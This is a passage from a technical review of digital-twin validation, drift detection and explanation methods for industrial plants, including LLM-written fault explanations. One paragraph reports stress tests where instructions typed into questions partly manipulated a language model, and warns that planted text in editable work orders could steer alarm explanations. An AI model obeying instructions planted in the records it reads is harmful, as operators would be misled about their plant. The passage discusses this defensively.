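A plant can find an outdated twin sooner if it tests the twin continually. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, do this for a laboratory model of a harbour crane, about 50 by 70 centimetres in size. They treat each ordinary run as an experiment:

1. Record the crane's position, its speed and the swing of the container.
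2. Simulate the same planned movement.
3. Calculate how far the simulation is from the measurements. One measure is the root-mean-square error, √[(1/N) Σ (Pᵢ − Dᵢ)²], where P is the prediction, D the measurement and N the number of readings.
4. Compare the error with a threshold, here the largest error in ten normal runs.
5. If the error is larger, re-estimate the model's parameters. If no parameter values restore the match, the crane has changed in a way that the equations don't cover, and somebody has to find new equations.

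The researchers wanted to imitate worn bearings, which lower the crane's top speed. They tried tightening screws on the crane's cart but could not return them to exactly their original position. Instead, they raised the top speed in the twin, which produces the same gap between crane and twin. This gap, the residual, does not show which of the two has changed, which is why the substitution works and why operators have trouble with such alarms.

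The root-mean-square error of the speed exceeded its threshold once the gap reached 5 per cent. The same error for the position exceeded its threshold at 10 per cent, and for the swing at 15 per cent. The average relative error of the position detected a gap of 2 per cent, while a third measure hardly worked at any size of gap. All three measures had worked in an earlier simulation of a different fault, a wrong rope length, so operators should test measures on their own equipment.

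Re-estimating the top speed gave an average of 0.294 metres per second, against a true value of 0.282. When the researchers started the search from a lower speed, after seeing that the crane was slower than planned, the average was 0.279. This is accurate enough to make the twin match the crane again. But if the bearings really had worn, the same procedure would have fitted the twin to a worn crane and stopped the alarm. Somebody should therefore be told when a parameter changes. A crew that learns the top speed has fallen by 5 per cent since March would check the bearings, whereas a silent update would hide the wear. A plant can also keep an unchanged copy of the twin from when the equipment was known to be healthy, and compare new data with both versions.

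Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) write in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* that most existing approaches either stop the machine to validate an updated model or put the model into service without validating it. They describe a safer arrangement in which a "live" copy of the model keeps working while software updates an "idle" copy and tests it on new data. The idle copy takes over only if it passes. This protects the plant against a botched update, but not against one that teaches the model to treat a fault as normal. A model fitted to data from a crane with worn bearings will pass the test because it predicts that crane's behaviour better than the old model does.

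### Detecting drift

A single strange reading can be an anomaly, but drift is a lasting change, and *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) argues that one sample can hardly establish a change in a whole distribution. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test accumulates evidence over many readings:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here, zₜ is the latest residual in typical units and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose k is 0.5 and the test reports drift when S passes 5. One outlier of 4 units raises S to 3.5, and if the next seven residuals are zero, S returns to zero. A steady residual of 1 unit would never trigger the pump's alarm, but it adds 0.5 each time and passes the limit at the eleventh reading. A second sum with the sign reversed detects downward drift. After the pump replacement, the current residual of −4 would push that sum over the limit at the second reading.

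Chen and colleagues point out that tests of this kind need little computation but detect a change only after predictions have worsened, and that a single number gives little information about the cause. Other tests compare the distribution of recent data with that of a reference period and can detect a change before the errors grow. A third group monitors how much new data would change each of the model's parameters. For the new pump, such a test could identify the parameter that links flow to current, but it could not distinguish a new pump from a wrongly scaled sensor.

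Some systems respond to drift without human approval. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), the software starts collecting data at a warning stage. If enough of its models later detect drift, it trains new autoencoders on that data and sets a new threshold. This works when the drift comes from installing a new pump, but if a pump is slowly failing, the new autoencoders would learn the failure as normal.

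### Uncertainty about the plant and about the model

Two kinds of uncertainty can make a twin's prediction unreliable. Uncertainty about the plant (aleatoric uncertainty) is variation that remains even with a good model, such as fluctuating demand or sensor noise. Uncertainty about the model (epistemic uncertainty) comes from a lack of knowledge, and suitable data can reduce it.

Quantile regression estimates the first kind. To find the flow that only 5 per cent of measurements exceed, engineers train a network with a penalty of 0.95 for each unit its estimate is too low and 0.05 for each unit it is too high. The total penalty is smallest when 95 per cent of the measurements lie below the estimate. Swapping the two penalties gives the lower limit, and 90 per cent of measurements should fall between the two limits.

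An ensemble estimates the second kind. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks agree where they had plenty of data and tend to diverge elsewhere. For the old cooling-water pump, whose training data ran from 20 to 40 amperes, the two kinds might look like this on an operator's screen:

| | Uncertainty about the plant | Uncertainty about the model |
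|---|---|---|
| Situation | 30 A, with unsteady demand | 48 A, above anything in the training data |
| Graph | One forecast of 150 l/min with a band from 138 to 162 | Five separate forecasts from 205 to 263 l/min |
| Message | "Flow normally varies this much at this load." | "The model has no data for this load. Do not rely on its forecast." |
| Sensible response | Ignore changes inside the band | Use other instruments and record the data for retraining |

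A single shaded band would hide this difference, and some users of the flotation prototype had trouble with such a band anyway. Combining the two is also technically doubtful. Chen and colleagues warn that an ensemble's spread depends on how engineers build the ensemble, and that adding this spread to a quantile band does not generally give a range that contains the promised share of measurements.

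Neither display would have revealed the new pump. The pump changed the relation between current and flow, but a current of 30 amperes is still ordinary, so five networks that predict flow from current would all wrongly forecast 150 litres per minute with high confidence.

An autoencoder that takes in all the signals can detect the unfamiliar combination, but a fault can also produce one. *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments* (2021) compared a cooler whose efficiency had fallen to 20 and then 3 per cent with a pressure sensor whose readings had been given artificial noise or drift. In both cases, the reconstruction error and both kinds of uncertainty generally rose. High uncertainty is therefore a good reason to take an independent measurement, but it does not show that the plant is sound.

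### Readable parts, unreadable whole

A twin built from a simulation is often no easier to check, even though engineers wrote its rules. Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar attribute this to interacting variables, effects that are not proportional to their causes, and random elements that make two runs of the same simulation differ. An engineer can read each of 20 on/off rules in a few seconds, but together they allow about a million combinations. Backup equipment also makes faults harder to trace, because the process carries on normally after a component fails.

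They found so little work on explaining simulation-based twins that they widened their search to simulations in general. Their table lists eight approaches. Three use language models to describe results in words, two calculate Shapley values for a simulation's inputs, two involve people in building or supervising the model, and one has the twin generate its own explanations. Several were applied outside industry, to air traffic, mental health and a simulation of predators and prey. In the air traffic case, the researchers fitted a simpler model to the simulator and explained that model instead, so the explanation is reliable only to the extent that the simpler model matches the simulator.

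Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar conclude that each approach covers isolated parts of a twin rather than its whole life cycle, that standard benchmarks are missing, and that systematic user studies are rare. They name data validation as a step that explanations could support, but their table assigns none of the eight approaches to it. This gap matters for the new pump because data validation is the step at which a plant would catch a bad sensor or data link.

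### Monitor, Analyse, Build, Explain

The self-explaining twin among the eight uses a scheme called MAB-EX, for Monitor, Analyse, Build, Explain. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, for equipment that software controls. Applied to the new pump, the four phases could work as follows:

1. Monitor: the software records sensor readings, controller commands and the questions people ask.
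2. Analyse: it looks for something that needs explaining, either because an operator asks or because the behaviour is unusual. Here, the current residual jumps on Tuesday afternoon.
3. Build: it searches an explanation model, which links events to their possible causes. This can be a tree with "current lower than expected" at the top and the four explanations as branches. Each branch has a condition to test, such as a recent work order for the pump.
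4. Explain: it puts the result into a form that suits the recipient. The operator reads that the pump is new and the twin out of date, while the developer also gets the old and new ratios of flow to current.

If no branch fits, a learning component extends the tree using input from experts or data analysis, so an explanation may come too late for the first event of its kind. Blumreiter and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the system must write such trees by hand and foresee what can happen. They suggest executable models of the system's behaviour as an alternative, which people could also use to answer questions about the future. They illustrate both approaches with an example of cars at a roadworks and report no test with users.

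The survey *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reports that later work uses a digital twin to produce the explanations. This is convenient when the plant is at fault, but a faulty twin's explanations will contain the same error as its predictions. The tree therefore needs evidence from outside the twin, such as work orders and handheld measurements.

### Explaining updates and recommendations

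A twin also has to justify any change it makes. Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins*, distinguish changes to what the twin measures, to its own model and to the behaviour of the physical system. They propose a design, using a warehouse with mobile robots as their example, but don't test it. They warn that a sensor anomaly can trigger recalibration by mistake, and say that an explanation would let a person notice this. If the pump's current sensor were reading low, recalibration would raise the twin's ratio of flow to current from 5 to 6 litres per minute per ampere and hide the sensor error.

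A useful notice of that update would give the old and new ratios, the period of data behind the change and the work order that justifies it. It would also list the recent alarms that the new model would not have raised, and provide a way to restore the old model. The list of alarms is probably the most important item for an operator, who can judge it without knowing how the model works.

When a system recommends a setting, operators need to know the goal, the predicted result, and what is predicted to happen if they leave the setting alone. Zhang and colleagues regard such what-if comparisons as partly self-explanatory. They also note that a system that optimises over a long period may recommend a step that makes matters worse at first. Without an explanation, an operator cannot tell such a step from a mistake. But explaining every trivial change would annoy people and slow them down, so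 minor updates belong in a log.

### Corrections from operators

Operators often know why a twin is wrong, for example because a pump is new or the wood chips are wet. In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) asked twelve pulp-mill operators to help design ways of passing this knowledge on. The software in the study forecasts how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres, will remain in the pulp. The researchers interviewed five operators, held workshops with six and had three others try a clickable mock-up.

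The operators had little interest in rating forecasts. One said the novelty would wear off "because you do not directly benefit from it". They preferred a graph into which they could drag a planned action or an outside influence, such as moisture in the wood chips, and see a new forecast at once. This helps them plan and labels the data with information that no sensor supplied. The final design also lets them mark a forecast as higher or lower than they expected and choose among several models, so that inaccurate ones gradually fall out of use. The operators wanted statistics on whether the AI was improving but rejected points and rewards.

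These preferences come from a few people at one kind of plant, and their feedback was not used to retrain a working model. Retraining is also hard to do immediately. Chen and colleagues write that a full Bayesian recalibration can take thousands to millions of simulations. At one second each, 100,000 simulations take 28 hours. Simpler methods can adjust a few parameters with every new reading, but a neural network may first need days of data from the changed plant. An operator who reports a new pump should therefore see an immediate effect, such as a note on the affected alarms, before the model is retrained.

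Wrong feedback can suppress true alarms, as the Boxberg operators feared. Suppose a worn bearing produces anomaly scores of 4, and operators keep rejecting the alarms because the pump still runs. The software adds the data from the rejected alarms to the healthy data until they make up a tenth of the total, then recalculates the threshold as the mean plus 2.5 standard deviations. The mean rises from 1.0 to 1.3 and the standard deviation from 0.8 to about 1.2, which moves the threshold from 3.0 to 4.2. The worn bearing no longer triggers an alarm, so operators get no further chance to correct their mistake. If the software also retrains the autoencoder on these data, the bearing's score will fall too.

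A "reject" button is too crude to tell a faulty plant from a faulty twin because it doesn't record the operator's reason for pressing it. The operator may mean that the sensor is broken, that the pump is new, that the deviation is real but harmless, or that there is no time to look. Of these, only the new pump clearly calls for a change to the twin. Asking for a reason takes a second click. Hashmati and colleagues also recommend showing past feedback, which would let the operator's coworkers notice doubtful entries.

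Engineers can also test an updated model on recordings of past faults before deploying it. If they have few recordings, they can simulate faults, for instance by subtracting 30 litres per minute from the flow signal in recent data. If the updated model no longer raises an alarm on these faults, the old one should stay in service.

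## Explanations written by language models

An alarm on the cooling-water pump gives the operator a score and a ranked list of signals. To interpret them, she may have to open a trend plot, check the pump's manual and search old work orders. A large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can combine all of this in a few sentences. It can also add a cause that no plant record supports.

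### Templates and generated text

The dashboard at Boxberg produces its text summary from a template, a set of fixed sentences with gaps that software fills in. For the dirty flow meter, a template might produce "Anomaly score very high. Water flow contributes 67 per cent. Similar anomaly on 14 May." A language model with access to the maintenance records could add that the flow is 30 litres per minute lower than expected from the motor current, and that a technician found dirt in the meter on 14 May.

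A template-based explanation cannot contain an invented work order, because every word comes either from the template's designers or from a field in the data. It can still be wrong, for instance if the attribution behind the 67 per cent is wrong. The main limitation of templates is that their designers have to foresee everything an explanation will need to include, which is hard when technicians write their notes in their own words. A plant can use a template for the measurements and generated text for the interpretation, so that the operator can tell them apart.

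Language models do better with summaries than with raw readings. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), the small model GPT-4.1-nano detected anomalies with an F1 score of 0.84 from summary statistics and 0.79 from raw readings. Even the higher score is about what a detector that always raised the alarm would get. Newer models are much stronger, but this result is still a reason to leave detection to other software.

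In *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026), software first describes each signal's trend, periodicity and deviations in words. The language model then works through a tree of possible diagnoses, using old maintenance documents and requesting further signals when needed.

### Detection first, explanation afterwards

Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, gave the diagnosis itself to a tool based on physical models of a plant's components, and used a language model only to explain the result to operators. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, apply the same division of labour to a digital twin that looks for cyberattacks. Their software repeats five steps:

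1. The twin checks the latest readings against constraints written by engineers, for example that inflow must match the change in a tank's level, or that opening a valve must raise the flow. Each constraint gets a violation score, and the largest becomes the twin's score.
2. The software keeps the highest score of the last 30 time steps. It also records which constraints the readings violate, for how long, and in which part of the process.
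3. If the score reaches a threshold, which engineers set using normal data, the software raises an alarm.
4. If the score reaches a second threshold of 0.60, the software sends a summary of the record to the language model GPT-5-mini. The summary contains numbered constraints, the duration of the violations and recent behaviour, all taken from the twin.
5. The language model returns a short explanation that cites the constraint numbers, with a confidence estimate and, where applicable, a likely stage of the attack. It cannot change the score, the thresholds or the alarm.

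The researchers tested this on HAI, a dataset from an industrial control testbed, and BATADAL, which represents a water distribution network. The twin detected 66 per cent of the attacks in HAI and 60 per cent in BATADAL. These rates are the same with or without the language model by design, so they are not evidence that the explanations are good. On HAI, the twin raised 20 false alarms over five recordings. Isolation Forest detected nearly every attack but raised 328 false alarms.

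Kampourakis and colleagues judged the explanations only qualitatively. In their published example, the language model describes two lasting mismatches that an operator can check, one between flow and tank level (constraint 4) and one between an actuator's state and its effect (constraint 7). It then suggests a possible attack on the process control, but the constraints do not show this, since a stuck valve could violate both. The guess is always right in a test where every labelled anomaly is an attack, but most faults in a plant have ordinary causes.

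On BATADAL, the software raises an alarm at 0.25 but does not call the language model until 0.60, which breaks the paper's own rule that the second threshold should never be higher than the first. Alarms between the two thresholds therefore come without an explanation, although these are probably the alarms where an operator is least sure what to do.

### When the language model takes part in the diagnosis

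*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) describes an earlier design in which the language model influences the alarm. Rules check for four known patterns of attack on the SWaT water treatment plant. If none matches, the language model receives 30 seconds of data and must return a type of attack, possible attack paths, countermeasures and a confidence score in a fixed format. One filter rejects answers in the wrong format, and another rejects attacks that are physically impossible given the state of the valves and pumps. An alarm also needs a majority of recent time windows to agree.

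The system detected all four test attacks and raised no false alarms in 1,400 seconds (about 23 minutes) of data. But the researchers had tuned the rules to these four attacks, and they write that the rules and the majority vote override any differences between language models. The test therefore provides little information about what the language model contributes. An invented attack that is physically possible would pass both filters, so the security agencies' advice against using language models for safety decisions applies more to this design than to one that only explains alarms.

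In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested language models that could overrule a diagnostic tool. Seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 runs of the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, first alone and then with a simple statistical classifier's diagnosis.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone (average) | 64.7% |
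| Language models given the classifier's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between language model and classifier | 92.8% |

The classifier's diagnosis helped the language models, but the classifier alone would have served the plant better. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the language model's own diagnosis was wrong, and in 140 of these the model still answered wrongly after seeing the classifier's diagnosis. The models abandoned their own correct diagnosis much less often, in 15 of 99 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of 15 corrections, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 but abandoned nine of its own 12 correct diagnoses. Instructing the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either did not help.

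The test favoured the classifier in two ways. The classifier had learned from 50 labelled examples of each condition, which few plants have, and the language models' prompt included a statement that the classifier's diagnosis was not physical evidence. A language model may diagnose faults better than a rough rule does. *OperAItor* (2026) compared a heuristic with two language models on 20 fault scenarios in a chemical process. The heuristic ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three methods ranked a true fault among their top three in every scenario.

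A plant with a validated diagnostic tool should therefore keep displaying that tool's answer and show any disagreement from the language model beside it. Given the 92.8 per cent in the table, such disagreements are probably worth checking.

### Grounding

An explanation is grounded if readers can trace each statement to a measurement, a document or a computed result. For example, "the flow is 140 litres per minute" comes from a sensor, "a technician cleaned the meter on 14 May" from a work order, and "the flow is 30 litres per minute too low" from a calculation. "The meter is dirty again" is a hypothesis, and a well-designed system would label it as one.

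*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system, already in early use, that is meant to keep a language model's output grounded in evidence. Ordinary software first compiles a packet of evidence about a machine, containing its alerts, work orders, summaries of its meter readings and a list of known failure modes. The language model may use only this packet. The model assigns the machine to a category such as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and fixed rules assign one separately, so a mismatch reveals a possible error. Putting the rules into the prompt raised agreement between the model and the rules from 70 to 91 per cent.

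Fewer than 1 per cent of the system's statements were counted as unsupported by the packet. This result is encouraging, but the measure was generous. Another language model scored the statements from 1 to 3, and only a score of 1 counted as unsupported, so a statement that went partly beyond the evidence could score 2 and pass.

*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a manufacturing system that takes its facts from a knowledge graph. The graph describes a robot arm that places screws and the models that predict whether the arm will succeed. When a user asks a question, the language model selects the relevant kinds of item in the graph, picks a starting point and follows links until it has enough information or finds nothing new.

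When asked which of two tasks was easier, the system chose picking up screws over placing them, partly because the graph linked no models to picking. This answer was traceable but poorly supported. The missing link may only mean that nobody had built a model for picking yet, and the system did not ask what "easier" meant.

### The wrong pump

Suppose two pumps together supply 300 litres of cooling water per minute. Pump A runs at a fixed speed, and a controller adjusts pump B to keep the total constant. A worn seal inside pump A lets water flow back, so the pump delivers only 120 litres per minute while still drawing 30 amperes. The controller speeds up pump B, which is healthy, to make up the difference.

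| Signal | Measured | Expected by the twin | Residual in typical units | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A, motor current (A) | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Pump A, flow (l/min) | 120 | 150 | −6 | 33% |
| Pump B, motor current (A) | 36 | 30 | +6 | 33% |
| Pump B, flow (l/min) | 180 | 150 | +6 | 33% |

The software adds up the shares for each machine and attributes 67 per cent of the anomaly to pump B. A language model that receives this result, the manual and the work orders could produce the following text:

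> Pump B accounts for two-thirds of the anomaly. Its motor current is 20 per cent above normal. The manual lists high current as a sign of bearing wear, and a work order from March mentions noise at pump B. Stop pump B and inspect its bearings.

All the facts in the explanation are correct and traceable, but its advice to stop pump B is dangerous because that would leave the plant with 120 of the 300 litres per minute it needs. A template would also have listed pump B first, but without a diagnosis or an instruction to stop it.

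| Check | Result | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each fact to its source | All are correct | No |
| Check the format and the equipment names | Both are valid | No |
| Compare the signs of the suspected fault with all the data | A worn bearing would not raise pump B's flow by 30 litres per minute | Yes |
| Calculate the flow per ampere | Pump B delivers the normal 5 litres per minute per ampere, pump A only 4 | Yes, and it points to pump A or its flow meter |
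| Compare the times of the changes | Pump A's flow fell before pump B sped up | Yes, if the plant stores readings often enough |
| Measure the vibration of pump B before stopping it | Normal | Yes |

The checks that work use knowledge of how pumps behave, or new evidence. Software can calculate the flow per ampere and include it in the language model's input. Kim found some support for this approach in tests on damaged bearings. Language models given the vibration frequencies typical of each kind of damage were, on average, 25 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after wrong advice. Merely regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem had no such benefit.

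It may also help to separate direct evidence of a fault from the fault's consequences. *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders* (2026) concerns faults on a vehicle test bench. In the language model's explanation of a faulty accelerator pedal, the pedal position is the direct evidence, and the signals it affected serve only as confirmation. For the two pumps, a language model would have to determine whether pump B's higher current was a cause or a consequence.

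Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *FaultExplainer*, published real examples of the same failure. Their software detects faults in the Tennessee Eastman process with principal component analysis and passes the six signals with the largest contributions to a language model, together with a description of the plant. Of the 15 faults, it detected 11. With a list of all 15 possible causes, GPT-4o included a correct one among its three suggestions for seven of the detected faults, and o1-preview for nine. The first suggestion was correct for only four and five. (These counts treat faults that the six signals cannot tell apart as the same.)

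One of the faults was a fluctuating temperature in the feed of chemical C, which was not among the six signals given to the models. GPT-4o attributed the fault to a loss of feed A, although the flow of A had risen by 44 per cent. The explanation from o1-preview was more convincing but equally wrong. It linked a slow change in the chemical reaction to each of the six signals. An explanation can account for all the signals supplied and still be wrong if the decisive one is missing.

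Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones reason much better. But a language model can't recover a measurement the software left out unless it can request more signals, as Li and Zhao's can.

### Records, questions and inexperienced staff

The strongest argument for these systems is that they can use written records, which most detectors ignore. According to O'Donncha and colleagues, an analyst needs 20 to 30 minutes to collect one machine's maintenance history, sensor data and alerts from separate systems, so plants regularly review only a small fraction of their machines. Their system takes 15 to 30 seconds, and they evaluated it on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites. The comparison leaves out the time a person needs to check the result, and the 20 to 30 minute estimate comes from conversations with practitioners. But even if checking took five minutes per machine, the system would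 save most of the analyst's time.

It is harder to establish how well language models use such records. In *AssetOpsBench*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one that included work orders or other operational context. They built their own benchmark from 4,200 work orders covering 11 years and sensor data from four chillers and two air-handling units. Developing its 141 tasks with reliability engineers took 18 months. In one task, the model is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use, and the right answer is that the data are insufficient because the chiller had been switched off.

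The benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) found that failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining several sources or working out how pieces of equipment are connected, all of which are routine steps in diagnosis. For example, finding out how often a pump has failed since its last overhaul requires counting across documents, which software can do reliably with a database query before the language model writes anything.

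Kim points out that AssetOpsBench and newer benchmarks such as FactoryBench, which uses data from industrial robots, test whether a language model can solve industrial problems, but not whether adding one improves on the diagnostic tool a plant already has.

A second advantage is that operators can ask follow-up questions, such as whether the same thing happened last winter, which a bar chart doesn't allow. Khan and colleagues' system has a chat window for this purpose, and Bayer and colleagues' system searches its graph again for each question. In 24 stress-test questions, the latter system mostly corrected false premises, but it often made assumptions when a question was unclear and offered guidance on actions it could not perform.

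Explanations written by language models could plausibly help less experienced staff, but this is almost untested. A language model can translate sensor codes like those at Boxberg and explain terms on request. Bayer and colleagues asked 20 people to rate answers from the viewpoint of a worker and of a developer, and the ratings were middling to high for both. But all 20 were AI professionals, and the researchers had checked the answers beforehand to remove the risk of factual errors. The raters said that unexplained technical terms could confuse workers, and they wanted a short summary first, with details available below.

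### Persuasive errors, delay and confidential data

A novice is also least able to notice that the screen shows the wrong pump. The text about pump B includes a reason, a manual citation and a recommended action, which makes it more persuasive than a bar chart with the same error. Kim cites earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it was correct. None of the industrial systems described here has been tested to see whether operators catch its mistakes.

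Delay is a smaller problem for single alarms. In *Detect First, Explain Later*, GPT-5-mini took one or two seconds per explanation, which is short compared with the ten minutes an operator has for an alarm. But generating explanations one after another for every alarm in the 11-minute flood at Milford Haven would have taken 69 minutes at 15 seconds each. *Detect First, Explain Later* limits the number of calls to the model by waiting at least 60 time steps between them, so most alarms in a flood would have no explanation of their own. The paper does not test using one explanation for the whole group.

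Confidentiality is a concern when the language model runs on another company's servers, because work orders, alarms and plant descriptions reveal how a plant operates and where it is weak. A plant can avoid sending them out by running a smaller model on its own computers. In the SWaT test, a local LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters gave the same detection results as the cloud model GPT-4.1-mini, although detection relied mostly on the rules. The vehicle study is better evidence. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters and a few worked examples in its prompt, classified faults better than every medium-sized and large model without examples. This shows that a local model can choose the right fault from a list, but the quality of its explanations needs a separate test.

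A local language model could still be manipulated through the records it reads. In stress tests, Bayer and colleagues typed questions containing instructions designed to manipulate the language model, which partly succeeded before it returned to the facts. A language model that reads work orders could encounter such instructions there too, so anyone able to edit a work order might influence the explanation of an alarm. Keeping the language model away from the alarm threshold and the controls limits the damage to a misleading text, which an operator can still check against the measurements.

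## How to tell whether an explanation helps

A fluent text about the wrong pump can persuade an operator, and a perfectly accurate bar chart can leave her no wiser. People who call an explanation good may have any of four tests in mind:

1. Faithfulness: does the explanation report what the model did?
2. Truth: is it right about the plant?
3. Understanding: does the reader grasp what it means?
4. Decisions: does she act better than she would have without it?

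An explanation can pass one test and fail the next. After the pump replacement, a chart that attributes two-thirds of the anomaly score to motor current is faithful to the outdated twin, but it sends the electrician to a healthy motor. A new operator can't use a message that correctly names a dirty flow meter if it gives only the meter's KKS code. She understands the message if it gives the meter's ordinary name, but it doesn't change her decision if she was already about to send a technician to that meter.

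An explanation can pass a later test and still fail an earlier one. For example, the broken tool that always names the flow meter is right whenever the meter is dirty, but its explanations are never faithful.

### Faithfulness to the model

In *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2024) measured faithfulness on data from a simulated steel mill. In cold rolling, a steel strip gets thinner as it passes through each of several pairs of rolls, four in this simulation. The data contained 20,000 samples of 42 variables, such as rolling force, speed and motor current. About 3 per cent of the samples were anomalous because of extra roll friction, a poor bearing, a weak motor or a wrong schedule for thinning the strip.

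The researchers trained eight detectors and explained their anomaly scores with SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, each in two settings, which made 48 combinations. They compared the explanations on computing time and three other measures. In the formulas, f is the anomaly score, x the sample and gᵢ the attribution of signal i.

- **Faithfulness** is the correlation between Σᵢ∈S gᵢ and f(x) − f(x_S). The software replaces a random set S of signals with baseline values, which gives the altered sample x_S, and records how far the score falls. If the explanation is faithful, the score falls most when the replaced signals have high attributions. The researchers used 100 random sets of 20 signals.
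- **Stability** is the largest value of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over samples x′ close to x. A low value means that a small change in the readings does not produce a very different explanation.
- **Compactness** is −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the share of signal i in the total attribution. It is 0 if one signal has the whole attribution and ln 42, about 3.74, if all 42 have equal shares.

An ordinary autoencoder was the best detector. It found 74 per cent of the anomalies, and 76 per cent of its alarms were correct. SHAP was the most faithful explanation method with every detector and usually the most stable. Cutting its reference samples from 100 to 20 saved a lot of time without making it less faithful. LIME did fairly well with tree-based detectors but poorly with autoencoders. Counterfactuals took longest and were usually the least faithful. Most explanations spread the attribution over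 many signals. The exceptions included SHAP's explanations of some motor faults, which had affected only one signal.

The example of the pump with the dirty flow meter shows weaknesses in the faithfulness measure. In the table, one reading at a time is replaced with its value on the ordinary day (30 amperes, 150 litres per minute or 4.0 bar).

| Reading replaced | Fall in the anomaly score | Contribution by squared residual | Exact Shapley value |
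|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Water flow | 4.4 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Outlet pressure | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The squared residuals correlate perfectly with the falls in the score. The Shapley values are exact by their own rule, but they are all equal, so their correlation is undefined. If the baseline is a healthy pump at the current load, the falls are 0, 8 and 0. The squared residuals still have a correlation of 1, even though they assign a third of the score to two healthy sensors. Correlation depends on the pattern of values across the signals, and adding the same amount to every signal's value does not change it.

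SHAP probably had an advantage in the steel mill test too, because it also works by replacing signals with reference values. Replacing 20 of 42 signals at random will often produce a state that no mill could be in, so the test partly measures how the detector behaves in states where nobody will use it. The counterfactuals were at a disadvantage because the researchers turned each one into an attribution by subtracting it from the sample, although a counterfactual describes changes that work together.

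A more basic limit is that even a faithful explanation can't help an engineer find a fault that the detector misses. Isolation Forest found none of the 37 motor faults in the validation data. SHAP can still describe its scores faithfully, and an engineer would learn why the detector scored a failing motor as normal, but that would only help her replace the detector.

The more explainable detector is sometimes slightly weaker at detection. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares a standard autoencoder for sound recordings with one that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. The second detected slightly fewer anomalies, but its explanations were more faithful and marked the time of the anomaly more precisely. A plant that has to send people to investigate anomalies may prefer the second model.

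### Truth about the plant

Jakubowski and colleagues knew which signals each simulated fault had disturbed, but they don't report how often the top-ranked signal was one of them. Elsewhere, the usual obstacle to such a count is a lack of suitable data. *Exathlon* (2020) introduced a public time-series benchmark with labelled explanations because there were almost none, which made it hard to compare the growing number of methods. Its data come from large data-processing jobs on a computer cluster, so it is a good test of whether a method can find a known cause among many signals, but a poor guide to how well the method will work on pipes and control loops.

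SWaT and WADI are suitable for testing localisation. However, a benchmark built only from manipulated signals leaves out faults such as a leaking tank, where no sensor in the ranking is the right answer, so it will make sensor rankings look more useful than they are.

Even the labels for when an anomaly occurs can be unreliable. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) named four defects in popular datasets and concluded that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion:

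- Some anomalies are trivial. One published method combined two kinds of neural network to exceed 90 per cent accuracy on part of a dataset from Yahoo, and a single line of code could reproduce much of that result.
- Anomalies are unrealistically frequent or crowded together.
- Some labels are wrong.
- Many recordings run until something fails, so a detector can score well by guessing that the end is anomalous.

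Industrial data have similar problems. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) found single "normal" time steps between anomalous stretches in a Tennessee Eastman dataset and in another called HRSS. These may be labelling errors. In one dataset, a single anomaly accounts for around 65 per cent of all anomalous time steps. If scored by time step, a detector that found only this anomaly would appear to find most anomalies.

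All four defects can distort a test of explanations. If an attack sets one sensor to an absurd value, almost any method will rank that sensor first. If a label is wrong, the test will count a correct explanation as an error.

Scoring rules can distort an evaluation more than faulty labels can. Many researchers have used point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any moment in it. Suppose a recording of 10,000 minutes contains one anomaly lasting 1,000 minutes, and a detector raises alarms at random in 1 per cent of all minutes. It will flag about 10 anomalous minutes and 90 normal ones, for an F1 score of 0.02. Point adjustment counts all 1,000 anomalous minutes as detected, which raises the score to 0.96.

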